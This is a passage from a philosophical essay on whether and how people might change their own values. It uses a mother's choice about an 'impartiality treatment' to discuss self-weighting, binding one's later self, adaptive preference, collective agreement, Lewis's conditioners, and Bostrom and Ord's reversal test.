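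Averaging also leaves open how large the weights should be, and the mother needs to know whether *w* is above 0.75. It doesn't settle whether her past selves should count, either. Pettigrew describes a woman who dreamed for years of playing in a band and now wants only to study physics. If her old dream has any weight, it might oblige her to spend some evenings on music she no longer cares about.

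### Putting two selves on one scale

The mother's sum also assumed that the 12 and the 4 are on the same scale. Nothing so far supports that, since the scale of each self's utility function is arbitrary. If we halve the later self's numbers, accepting is worth 6 to her instead of 12, and the average becomes

4(1 − *w*) + 6*w* = 4 + 2*w*,

which can never be more than 6. No weight is then large enough to make the mother accept. If we double the later numbers instead, accepting wins as soon as *w* is above 0.3.

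| Worth of accepting to the later self | Weight she needs for accepting to win |
|---|---|
| 6 | No weight is enough |
| 12 | Above 0.75 |
| 24 | Above 0.3 |

Her later preferences, taken by themselves, are identical in all three rows. Economists know this problem from comparisons between people, and in 2015 the philosopher R. A. Briggs raised it for comparisons between one person's selves.

One solution Pettigrew considers comes from John Harsanyi, who thought that people could compare their lives by imagining themselves in one another's place. The mother might then compare being her present self in one outcome with being her impartial self in another. This would work if she could imagine the impartial self accurately, but people often can't do this in the cases where they most need the comparison.

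A simpler rule assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. Pettigrew objects that this makes values depend on how vividly a person can imagine disasters. Suppose a man values lemon ice cream at 0.5, halfway between the worst and best things he can think of. He then imagines a torture as far below his old worst outcome as his best is above it. His scale is now twice as long, and the ice cream rises to 0.75, though he likes it no more than before.

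Two outcomes that both selves value equally would be enough to put their values on a common scale. Aneri's taste in ice cream doesn't supply them, even if she says that joining the police hasn't changed how much she likes chocolate or vanilla. A full description of an outcome includes her job as well as her dessert, and she now values every outcome in which she is a police officer more than she did. At most, the difference in value between chocolate and vanilla has stayed the same, which fixes the size of the units on her later scale but not where its zero is.

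The choice of zero doesn't matter when the same two people will exist whatever we do, because adding 5 to all of one person's numbers raises every option by the same amount. But the impartial mother exists only if her present self accepts. Adding 5 to her numbers doesn't change her preferences, yet it makes accepting worth 17 to her and leaves refusing at 10, so accepting wins when *w* is above about 0.46 instead of 0.75.

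Pettigrew's own answer is that a person can compare a change in how much she values something with a difference between two things she valued before. By the mother's present values, refusing is worth 6 more than accepting. Saying that the impartial life will be worth 12 to her means that its value to her will rise by 8, which is more than that difference. If it will rise by only a third of the difference, the life will be worth 6 to her, and she should refuse. Two such comparisons are enough to fix the common scale, while one only places a single outcome on it.

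This at least turns an arbitrary choice of numbers into a question that a person could try to answer, though perhaps not reliably. Someone who has changed may misremember how much she used to care, and the mother would need the answer before the treatment, when the self who could look back on it doesn't yet exist.

### Experiences that a person cannot foresee

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks we can't make such an estimate for some important decisions. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines you have the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say it is wonderful and that no human could understand it. You can't find out what it would be like without doing it. It would also change what you care about, so the fact that you now find drinking blood repulsive tells you little about whether you would enjoy your new life. Paul thinks having a first child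 is similar in both respects.

If Paul is right, the mother has no basis for the 12. She could ask women who have had the treatment, but Paul doubts that their reports can replace her own grasp of what her life would be like. Pettigrew's rule also depends on how strong the preferences are. If every treated mother said she was glad, this would show that they preferred their new lives, but not how strongly they preferred them on the scale they used before.

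Paul suggests that people might choose such experiences for the sake of discovery. Someone may become a parent because she wants to find out who she will be as one, rather than because she expects to like it. This describes well why some people emigrate or have children. But it is a rather weak reason for the impartiality treatment, since the daughter would bear some of the consequences of her mother's curiosity.

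The mother may know more about her choice than the would-be vampire does, however. She already knows what it is to love a child, though she can't easily picture feeling that way about every child on the ward, and then about those in the next town. She can also predict a good deal without having those feelings, such as how many evenings she would spend away from home. She can judge those facts well enough by her present values, which is one reason to trust the 4 more than the 12.

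### Binding a later self

So far the person making the choice has been deciding how much weight to give her future self's preferences. She might instead try to prevent her future self from acting on them. Everyday temptation provides the simplest examples, and Pettigrew (2021) gives one in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. At one o'clock he wants to spend five minutes on social media, and he would rather spend none than thirty. But he knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty minutes, and that when he logs off he will wish he had stayed for five.

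If he can predict his own behaviour, he will see that logging on means thirty minutes online, and he will stay off. If he can install an app that cuts him off after five minutes, he can have what he wants most, less the cost of the app. Some philosophers think he could also plan to log off after five minutes and keep to the plan. Pettigrew doubts that this can be a general rule, because a person who always kept to the plans that once seemed best to her could never act on new preferences.

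Most people side with the one o'clock self here, perhaps because the temptation is brief and the old preference soon returns. The choice is harder when the change is permanent. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. Years later his ideals have faded, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

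Pettigrew describes a modern version of the case. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities after he retires, and the decision is binding. He wants to accept, but expects that by then he will want his children to have the money.

The nobleman's ideals will fade whether or not he signs, so, unlike in the mother's choice, the same middle-aged man will exist in both outcomes. To weigh that man's wishes against his own, the nobleman needs to know the size of the units on the later scale, but not where its zero is.

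Many readers admire the young man and hope that his wife will keep her promise. But suppose he had been a convinced defender of serfdom who was afraid of growing soft, and had made her promise never to let him free anybody. The reasoning would be the same, and it would be good news if she broke her word. Judging by present values protects a person's ideals and her prejudices equally well. Nor would giving the later self more weight help in general, since it would favour the reformed defender of serfdom and the lapsed socialist alike. What separates the two cases is that one man's values got better with age and the other's got worse, and to say so we need a standard that doesn't depend on which self came first. (Parfit was interested in whether the middle-aged man is still the person to whom the wife gave her promise, a question about personal identity.)

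### Wanting whatever one already has

If satisfying future preferences counts in favour of a change, there seems to be a cheap way to a better life, which is to want whatever one already has. Suppose the daughter has asthma, and the mother can spend a year getting it properly treated. This is worth 10 to her, now and later. Or she can take a pill that makes her perfectly content with things as they are, wheezing included. By her present values the pill is worth 2, and by her new ones 20. With a weight of *w* for the later self, taking it scores

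2(1 − *w*) + 20*w* = 2 + 18*w*,

which is more than 10 once *w* is above 4/9. A mother who gave her two selves equal weight should therefore take the pill and leave her daughter wheezing.

Philosophers and economists call a less fanciful form of this problem adaptive preference. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen has argued that people who live in lasting deprivation often learn to want only what seems possible, so a survey of their satisfaction can make their situation look much better than it is. A woman who has never been allowed to study may say sincerely that she doesn't want to, but that is a poor reason to keep barring her from school.

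Elster distinguishes the fox's change of heart, which the fox doesn't notice, from deliberate attempts to shape one's own desires, such as the Stoics recommended. The contentment pill is deliberate, so his criticism of the fox doesn't directly apply to it. The pill still seems wrong, but adaptation alone can't be the reason. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has done something sensible, since she has given up a desire she could no longer satisfy and nobody is worse off for it. The mother's case is different because she could have had her daughter treated, and the harm falls on the girl, who can't breathe.

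A defender of weighted selves could reply that the contented mother should get very little weight. That is plausible, but the reason has to be that her new values are worse or that she acquired them in a bad way. It can't be that she is a later self, because the chess player is one too. Pettigrew describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man into adopting a child. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad it did so. One well-known test of such influence, from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on "nudges", is whether the people influenced approve once they know the facts. The man does, but his approval, like a brainwashed zealot's gratitude, doesn't make the government's behaviour right.

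The weights therefore can't replace a standard for judging values. They are most useful for choosing between two respectable sets of values, such as Aneri's before and after she joins the police. The mother doesn't need to average her present values with those of someone who no longer minds her child's illness.

Unlike a contentment pill, the impartiality treatment would, if anything, give the mother more to be unhappy about. Any child's illness could then ruin her week, as one child's can now. The life that follows might be worth much less than 12 to her later self, and perhaps less than the 4 it is worth to her now. The case for accepting would then have to rest mainly on what the treatment does for the other children, but a sum over the mother's selves includes those children's interests only as far as one of those selves cares about them.

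## Agreeing on new values with other people

According to the argument for redesign, people could adopt a better specification if they *agreed* on it. So far the mother has been deciding alone, but her daughter would have to live with the result, and the argument is about everyone's values. Agreement might be evidence that the new values are better, or it might give permission to whoever makes the change. It might also do neither and only help people act together.

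### What agreement supplies

A result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows how agreement can be evidence. Suppose three people each judge whether equal concern would be better than partiality. Each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and nobody's mistakes depend on anyone else's. The chance that at least two of them are right is

0.6³ + (3 × 0.6² × 0.4) = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648,

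so the majority does better than any one of them, and a larger group would do better still. But if each person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority's chance falls to 0.352, and adding people makes it worse.

The assumption that people make independent mistakes is hard to defend here. If selection gave all parents the same bias, asking a million of them is little better than asking one. They would also be judging partiality by the values that the proposal would change. Most parents would probably vote to keep putting their own children first, and a year after the treatment they would probably vote against going back. Agreement is better evidence when it comes from people who started with very different views. If a devoted father and a strict utilitarian both think that parents shouldn't choose which child a doctor sees first, a shared bias is less likely to explain their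 agreement.

An adult who understands a treatment that would change her values can agree to it for herself, but a majority can't agree to it on behalf of someone who objects. Carlsmith thinks it matters whether people consent, whether they understand what they are getting into, whether they are free to decline, and how the influence works. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but he would not want them to do it by adjusting his brain directly. He doesn't think their values being objectively correct would make this acceptable. For example, a Christian can believe that Christianity is true and still oppose the Inquisition.

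He allows an exception for defending others. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him with a drugged dart that will make him permanently kind. Carlsmith thinks this is permissible because the man is about to commit murder. It would be wrong to use the same dart on a law-abiding neighbour who likes to stack boxes of paperclips in her backyard, however odd her values are. A mother who favours her daughter is much more like the neighbour. If she tries to push ahead of a sicker child, a hospital rule can stop her without changing what she cares about.

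Some people can't give or refuse permission because nobody asks them. Pearce (2014), in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?*, imagines two slave owners, Jill and Jane, who both want a comfortable life. Both know that their slaves' desire for freedom is stronger than their own desire for comfort. Jill frees her slaves, but Jane keeps hers, reasoning that they have no means of getting what they want. Pearce, a philosopher who campaigns for the abolition of suffering, considers Jane irrational. That is a loose use of the word, since she serves her own preferences quite efficiently. But the example shows that an agreement among slave owners would justify little, because the slaves have no say in it. An agreement among parents to care less about their children would have the same defect.

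Agreement can still be useful if it only coordinates what people do. Suppose ten parents each have one child and ten spare hours a week. If only one mother takes a treatment that makes her impartial among the children, she divides her hours among all ten, and her daughter's share falls from ten hours to one. If all ten parents take it, her daughter gets an hour from each of them, and the group can give extra time to any child who falls ill. An hour from each of ten adults may still be a poor replacement for one devoted parent. The mother could therefore reasonably refuse to take the treatment alone but accept it if the others promised to join her. But the ten parents could coordinate just as well on a bad change, such as ignoring every child outside their group.

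### When majorities go round in a circle

Seeking agreement may also fail to produce an answer. Suppose a community is deciding whether to keep partiality towards one's own children (K), halve it (H) or remove it entirely (F). The community divides into three groups of equal size.

| Group | Ranking | Why they might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Traditionalists | K, H, F | Parents should put their own children first |
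| Moderates | H, F, K | Some favouritism is fine, but the present amount does the most harm |
| Purists | F, K, H | Equal concern is best, but a half measure would give children neither a devoted parent nor an impartial community |

If the community votes on two options at a time, K beats H with the votes of traditionalists and purists, H beats F with those of traditionalists and moderates, and F beats K with those of moderates and purists. Each option wins by a two-thirds majority. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the community's preferences form a cycle, like those of the stamp collector who kept paying to trade her stamps.

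The outcome then depends on the order of the votes. If K faces H first, K wins and then loses to F. If H faces F first, H wins and then loses to K. If F faces K first, F wins and then loses to H. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the community's values.

Other voting rules don't help much. If voters give two points to their first choice and one to their second, all three options tie. A rule that requires everybody's consent keeps whatever is already in place. The traditionalists would veto any move away from K, but if F were in place, the purists would veto any move away from F. Adding up the strength of people's preferences requires a common scale, and rankings don't provide one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no method of combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking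 can meet all four of these modest conditions: it works whatever rankings people have, respects unanimous preferences, ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and doesn't let one person dictate the result.

Not every disagreement produces a circle, though. If the purists came to see H as a step towards F and ranked it above K, H would beat both rivals. Discussion can sometimes produce this sort of change even when nobody gives up a favourite.

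People may also agree on the wording of a set of values and then disagree about what it requires. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who points out that the main moral systems give nearly the same advice about familiar cases, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. Alexander says that utilitarianism, taken to extremes, would lead to a universe filled with rats on heroin, while religious morality would lead to everyone singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. A specification of values for all of humanity would have to cover cases far outside ordinary experience, so two people who had always agreed about charity might sign it and then be horrified by each other's interpretation.

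Carlsmith describes the claim that people would agree on values if they reflected for long enough as a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". One reason to doubt it, raised by a commenter on *What's wrong with simplicity of value*, a LessWrong discussion, is that if people could keep modifying themselves without restriction, the result would be very sensitive to where they started. Carlsmith's friends already disagree about large questions. Some would be content with a future in which people repeat the best possible experience forever, which Yudkowsky regards as nearly worthless.

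### A specification that fits in one sentence

A short specification might be easier to agree on, and Pearce has been promoting one since 1995. He wants to abolish suffering throughout the living world and replace it with gradients of well-being. People now notice that a stove is hot because it hurts, and that they are wasting their time because they are bored. In Pearce's scheme, they would always feel good, but to varying degrees, and would notice such things because they felt less good. Touching a hot stove might take someone from delight to contentment.

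In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, an interview marking the proposal's thirtieth anniversary, Pearce and Joy (2025) discuss how parents might choose genes that give their children a higher hedonic set-point, the level of mood to which a person tends to return. Pearce wants scientists to study people who are already extremely cheerful and look for drawbacks that aren't obvious. One of his examples is Jo Cameron, who has a rare genetic make-up and feels almost no pain.

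Pearce thinks that people with very different beliefs could support the proposal to end suffering. He points out that the Bible does not forbid anyone to modify their genes, and that the World Health Organization already defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. He compares a life without pain to surgery without pain, which hardly anyone now opposes. He is a negative utilitarian, who believes that preventing suffering is all that ultimately matters, but he worries that saying so puts people off. They soon ask him whether it would then be best to destroy the world. He can still reasonably seek their agreement, since people often support the same policy for different reasons. But those reasons would matter again once suffering was gone and everyone had to decide what to do next.

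In his earlier forum posts, Pearce wondered whether rival utilitarians could reach a compromise on a cosmic scale. Negative utilitarians would be satisfied as long as nobody suffered. Preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy people's preferences, would mostly accept raising people's moods if it was done carefully and safely. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, could fill the surrounding space with matter arranged to produce pure pleasure, and the other two schools wouldn't mind. Pearce himself asked whether this was too optimistic. The compromise is also only among utilitarians, so it would do nothing for someone who thinks grief is the right response to a death.

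The proposal also needs almost everyone to take part. Pearce expects suffering to last for several more centuries, partly because the old genes will persist unless all prospective parents edit their children's genes. He hopes for global consent to his plans for wild animals, "or at least acquiescence". People can acquiesce just because they have lost the argument or given up.

Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* warns against short formulas of this kind. He was writing about goals for a superintelligent machine, but his argument applies equally to a specification for human beings. Even a mother's love for her daughter and the daughter's love for her mother are separate values, and a formula that left out one such value could do terrible damage. Yudkowsky mentions Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots look after people so thoroughly that the people no longer control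 their own lives.

Yudkowsky imagines someone proposing that complexity is the only thing worth pursuing. When a critic asks about parental love, this person replies that relationships between parents and children are complex, so a superintelligence would encourage them. Yudkowsky answers that a mind that really wanted complexity would keep looking for something more complex than a family. He adds that someone who defends complexity by saying it leads to parental love shows that they wanted parental love all along.

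One reader of the essay defended compression as an exercise, in which he tries to state his morality in as few principles as possible and examines any case where the short version gives an answer that seems wrong. He says he often decides that his original view needed to change. This seems a good way to find mistakes, as when a person can't think of any principle behind her contempt for a neighbour. But it only works if she compares the two versions case by case and is willing to keep the longer one, and a community that had adopted the short version would no longer have the longer one to compare it with.

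How much of this counts against Pearce depends on which version of his proposal he is defending. In the interview he says that raising people's set-points doesn't oblige them to change their values, relationships or preferences, and doesn't impose anyone else's idea of paradise. He compares it to waking up tomorrow in an extremely good mood. If so, he is not offering a formula for what people should want, and Yudkowsky's objection hardly applies. The mother would still love her daughter more than other children and still want her to get well, but she would be happier while she looked after her.

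But Pearce then says that this is the "homely story" he tells a conservative audience, and that in practice the change would transform life beyond anything people can imagine. He also says that archaic humans should be "reprogrammed or retired". Agreeing to a permanent good mood does not mean agreeing to these further changes.

Even the everyday version might change more than it appears to. In his forum posts, Pearce says that stimulating part of a person's brain can make everything seem funny, even her own child drowning. He considers this amusement mistaken because it misrepresents what is happening to the child. For the same reason, a mother who could never feel worse than content might not perceive her daughter's pain accurately. Pearce could answer that the child would not be in pain either, and that the mother's mood would still fall when something went wrong. Nobody has tested whether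 a small fall in mood would move her to act as quickly as dread does.

Asking the blissful people afterwards wouldn't help much either. Pearce complains that pleasure is so corrupting that it leads most people to accept a life full of pain, and even to have children who will suffer too. If ordinary pleasure makes people judge their own lives poorly, much more of it would not help them judge the life he wants to give them.

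### Lewis on people who do not yet exist

Most of the people a permanent change would affect haven't been born yet, so they can't agree to it. This is part of what troubled C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao and thought cultures all over the world had recognised. He imagined a future generation that no longer believed in it and had learned to give its descendants whatever values it liked. He called the people in charge the conditioners.

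Lewis thought that whenever people gain power over nature, some of them gain power over others, and earlier generations gain power over later ones. Once a generation had mastered human nature, it would rule everyone who came after it. Its descendants might have wonderful machines, but their ancestors would already have decided how those machines would be used. A few hundred people in that generation would make the decisions for billions.

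Lewis also asked how the conditioners would choose. Teachers had always tried to shape their pupils, but they were passing on a standard they themselves had to obey. He compared these teachers to old birds teaching young birds to fly, and the conditioners to a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. In one of his examples, a Roman father tells his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is sharing something he takes to be true, but if he merely finds it useful for his son to believe it, he is conditioning the boy.

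The conditioners couldn't let duty guide them, because they would be deciding whether later people should have a sense of duty at all. As Lewis put it, "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." They would have only their impulses left, so they would be obeying nature while thinking they had conquered it. He expected the desire for their own pleasure to win, because it had never depended on a belief in objective values and so could survive the loss of that belief.

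Carlsmith considers Lewis's book instructive but often sloppy, and he rejects its claim that only impulse would remain. Conditioners who love joy could refuse to start loving cruelty because they don't want a cruel world, just as Gandhi would refuse the pill that would make him want to kill. Carlsmith also points out that even if a world without objective values would be dreadful, that doesn't show that objective values exist. If Lewis were right that shaping others without the Tao is tyranny, a ruler who wrongly believed that the Tao supported him would still be a tyrant, and harder to correct.

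Carlsmith thinks some of Lewis's worry is justified. If there is an objective morality, losing sight of it would be a disaster. People who believe in one can also more easily explain how teaching someone new final values differs from conditioning, since they can say the teacher is helping her pupil see something that is there. Carlsmith's own answer to Lewis has a limit too, because conditioners who loved domination could judge that love by its own standard and decide to keep it.

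On power, Carlsmith accepts that even a worldwide democratic decision would involve very few of the people it affected. If a thousand generations of the same size followed, fewer than one in a thousand of those people would have had a vote. But he thinks Lewis confuses changing a person's values with influencing which people will exist. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to be alive. You have not wronged Alice as you would if you broke into her house and altered her brain, because she never existed. Carlsmith also thinks Bob is not a slave, because he makes his own choices even if you knew what they would be.

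This is a better reply to the charge of slavery than to the complaint about power. Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. Each copy would be glad to exist, just as Bob is, but the dictator would still have taken the future from everyone else.

The conditioners could step back, but then the values of later generations would depend on other people's attempts to influence them, or on processes no one guides. Carlsmith doesn't think either has a better claim in principle. He recommends that humanity become much wiser before making any irrevocable choice, and that it choose through a fair and inclusive process. Irrevocability matters because Lewis's complaint is much stronger against a change that later people can't undo than against one they can examine and reverse.

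### Choosing traits for a child

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a moral rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free discussion. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he applies a related idea to parents who would choose their children's genetic traits. Parents who raise a girl to be a pianist influence her through hopes and reasons that she can reject. When she is older, she can argue with them and give up the piano, but she can't argue with a decision they made about her genes before she was born.

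Habermas fears that such a person might not see herself as the sole author of her own life. He also thinks she and her designer can never have an equal relationship, because she can't design them in return. He makes an exception for preventing severe disease, because parents can fairly assume the child would agree.

Pearce could use this exception for a child who would otherwise inherit crippling depression or constant pain. It would not cover permanent bliss, and it wouldn't obviously cover impartiality. Someone whose parents had made her equally concerned about everyone might reasonably be glad of it or wish they hadn't, so the parents could not assume either answer.

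The usual reply is that parents already shape their children's values without consent. Carlsmith imagines a parent who wonders whether to teach a young child to share, since the child might at heart be a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, and would on reflection despise such lessons. A small child probably doesn't have such definite values yet. Carlsmith describes her as partly an agent and partly a lump of clay, so her parents can't simply ask who she wants to be. If they decide to teach her nothing, that will shape her as well.

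This reply shows that lack of consent isn't enough to condemn an influence, or all parents would be guilty, but some influences may still be less acceptable than others. Habermas is right that it matters whether a person can later question what others did to her, but that depends only loosely on whether they influenced her through genes or upbringing. An adult can learn to control a temper she inherited, whereas a fear instilled in early childhood may stay with her however often she argues against it. Parents considering any of these methods should ask how much their child will be able to understand and undo.

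By that test, the mother's own treatment is less troubling than giving her daughter the genetic equivalent, because the mother can reverse her treatment. But her daughter can't get back the years in which her mother was impartial, and she can be asked what she thinks about that while she is still a child.

### When the process changes the preferences

The process of reaching agreement on values can also change what people want. Suppose a government sets up a commission to find out which values people would like to have and to carry out whatever they approve. The commission also runs the schools. At the start, 40 per cent of people approve of equal concern for all children. After ten years of lessons and films about it, 70 per cent approve, and the commission goes ahead. It can truthfully say that it followed the public's wishes. But it could have said the same if it had spent those ten years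 praising family loyalty, because 70 per cent might then have approved of keeping partiality towards family.

If either campaign would have succeeded, we learn from the result how effective the lessons were but very little about which values are better. This is true even if no one lied or acted in bad faith. The commission's instructions would also allow it to encourage wishes that are easy to satisfy, as the contentment pill does.

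It could avoid this by consulting only the preferences people had before it began, but that would tie everyone to the opinions of a particular year, including opinions about choices they had never faced. Parents, priests and advertisers had also already influenced those preferences. Replacing people's actual wishes with idealised ones would not be enough either. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which would have an AI follow what humanity would want if people knew more and had grown up closer together, still has to assume some particular way of growing up.

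A more practical rule would forbid lies, threats and drugs that impair people's judgement. It would exclude some of the worst methods, but honest teachers could still lead people in different directions by choosing which true stories to tell. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, an abstract for a 2023 workshop, argues that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. The same standard would suit the commission, and it rules out freezing everyone's values, since that would prevent legitimate changes too. But the commission can't use approval alone to tell which changes are legitimate, because it can produce that approval itself.

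The difficulty grows if the commission proceeds in small steps. Suppose parents initially give their own child's recovery 100 times the weight of a stranger's, as the mother did before the treatment. Each generation is willing to halve the weight it grew up with but would reject a larger change. The weight falls to 50, then 25, and after seven generations it is about 0.8, so parents care slightly less about their own children than about strangers. Every generation approved of its own step, but the first would have been appalled by the final result. To get people's real agreement, the commission would have to tell them where the steps were likely to lead and ask whether they accepted that outcome before it began teaching them to like it.

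## Checking a proposed change for bias and hidden costs

People can agree on a change, know where it leads and still misjudge it. They may refuse an improvement because they are used to things as they are, or accept a change without noticing what they will lose.

### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. The customers were in two groups, one of which already had much more reliable service than the other. In the group with more reliable service, about 60 per cent chose to keep it, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with less reliable service, 58 per cent chose to keep it, and again fewer than 6 per cent chose the service that the other group had. Bostrom and Ord take this and many similar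 findings as evidence of status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

They propose a test for this bias. When someone believes that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse overall, we ask her whether changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse. If she says yes, she should explain why the present level is best. A quantity that can take many values usually has few levels at which every small change would make things worse, so it would be surprising if we happened to be at one of them. If she has no explanation, we have reason to suspect bias, though not proof.

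The main example is a safe way to raise human intelligence. Some critics fear that cleverer people would get bored sooner or invent worse weapons. Hardly any of these critics would welcome a safe way to make people less intelligent, so they have to explain why the current level is right. The test doesn't always favour change. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles. A critic can also pass the test by welcoming the opposite change. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, seems to think that parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they have now.

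Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists have a therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and almost everyone would want to use it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they ever were unless someone intervenes. Adding more poison to prevent this would be absurd. But leaving the water alone has the same result as giving the therapy to people whose water was always clean, which suggests that giving it to them would also have been good. The example separates two meanings of "the status quo", the present level and whatever happens if nobody intervenes.

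### Both tests on the impartiality treatment

The mother now values her daughter's recovery 100 times as much as a stranger's, and the treatment would make her value the two equally. The reversed treatment might make her value her daughter's recovery 10,000 times as much. She would then give up the certain recovery of a thousand other children for any chance above one in ten of saving her daughter. Most parents would refuse both treatments, so it seems they should explain why 100 is about right.

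But these are very large changes, and Bostrom and Ord accept that their test is less conclusive for such changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best level. A parent could refuse both treatments because she thinks the best weight is 30. Asking her about weights of 90 and 110 would be more revealing.

It also helps to separate the mother's love for her daughter from her concern for strangers. She can easily explain why she would not want to love her daughter less or more, since neglected and smothered children both suffer. It is harder to explain why she should care about other people's children exactly as much as she does. Hardly anyone would want her to care less about them, so someone who thinks it would be bad for her to care even slightly more has to explain what is special about the present amount.

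The double reversal test gives a similar result. Suppose a chemical in the water doubles every parent's partiality from 100 to 200, and a permanent therapy brings it back to 100. When the chemical disappears, partiality will fall to 50. Many parents would take a drug to prevent this if it meant loving their own children less, and that would not be absurd. Few would want to prevent it if they were instead going to care twice as much about other children. This is some evidence for a modest increase in concern for strangers, but not for reducing parents' love for their own children.

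The reversal test is nevertheless harder to apply to values than to intelligence. Because of goal preservation, the mother will tend to think the weight she now gives her daughter is best, whatever it is, so there is no coincidence to explain. The test works again if she judges the weight by something else, such as how many children on the ward recover and how her daughter gets on. It would be surprising if a weight of 100 were exactly right by that standard.

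### Transition costs and risk

Someone can oppose a change without thinking the present level is ideal. Bostrom and Ord mention that the United States might be right not to adopt the metric system, even though it is better, because switching would cost so much. Families and hospitals have likewise adapted to parents who favor their own children. Nurses can usually count on each child having a parent at the bedside who will notice a missed dose and complain. If half the parents on a ward became impartial, the nurses would have to find out which children had lost this protection.

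Bostrom and Ord answer that people have to adjust only once, whereas the benefits of an improvement last. This is a good reply if the change is permanent. In a short trial, families would go through most of the difficulty of adjusting but get little of the benefit, so a disappointing trial would not show that a lasting change would also disappoint.

Risk can also justify leaving things alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treatment has a 95 per cent chance of producing a benefit of 10 and a 5 per cent chance of doing harm that counts as a loss of 300. Its expected value is

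(0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 300) = 9.5 − 15 = −5.5,

so the mother should refuse, although the treatment would probably turn out well. Bostrom and Ord point out that unexpected results can also be good. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or humour. Greater intelligence would also help people to deal with dangers such as pandemics.

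Impartiality offers less of this second kind of protection. A more intelligent population would be better at noticing and repairing its mistakes, including mistakes about intelligence. But a mother whose love had faded might be worse at noticing that her daughter was unhappy, and mind it less when she did.

### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with something more valuable. In his view, a person can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for how much value it contains. She can also value it for its special relation to her. He adds that people must accept some things as given rather than try to control everything.

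*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) illustrates the idea with the Book of Job. God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, along with twice as many animals as he had before. It would be wrong to tell Job that he has come out ahead, because he had reason to want those particular children to live, and new ones do not make up for losing them.

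Nebel applies this to the reversal test. A person who opposes both more and less intelligence may have a legitimate reason, since either change could damage an existing way of life that has value. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reason might not outweigh the benefits of the change. He also thinks that people who believe all reasons come from preferences have little basis for calling status quo bias irrational. On their view, a fully informed and consistent person who simply prefers what exists makes no mistake.

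The mother could say that her love for her daughter is valuable and that she has a reason to keep it, even if an impartial love would be more valuable. This is a strong objection to a treatment that would weaken her love, but a weaker one to a treatment that would leave it intact and make her care more about other children. Cohen's principle also protects only what has value, so she can't use it to defend pushing ahead of a sicker child unless she first shows that there was something good about it.

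The principle would protect impartiality just as well once people had become impartial. If all parents took the treatment and came to love every child on the ward, their love would be an existing thing of value, and they would have a reason not to go back. Cohen's argument gives people a reason to hesitate before replacing their values, but it doesn't establish which values they should have.

Other philosophers accept many of Cohen's examples but explain them differently. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that a thing's history can be part of what makes it valuable, so a replacement without that history may be less valuable than it seems. The history of the mother's love includes years of sitting up with her daughter at night, and no treatment could give her the same history with a stranger's child. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and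 Justified Attachment*, argues that we have reason to keep things because people feel pain when they lose something they are attached to. On that account, a treatment that painlessly ended the mother's attachment might seem harmless to her, but it could still hurt her daughter, who would remain attached to her.

### Why evolution has not already made the change

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) recommends asking why humans have not already evolved a proposed change if it would be an improvement. It compares evolution to a great engineer whose work amateurs should be slow to alter. The comparison is deliberately imperfect, and wherever it fails, people can hope to do better than evolution. An updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), mentions mice genetically engineered for better memory that also became more sensitive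 to pain. If nobody can explain why evolution did not make an apparent improvement, the change may have a hidden drawback of this kind.

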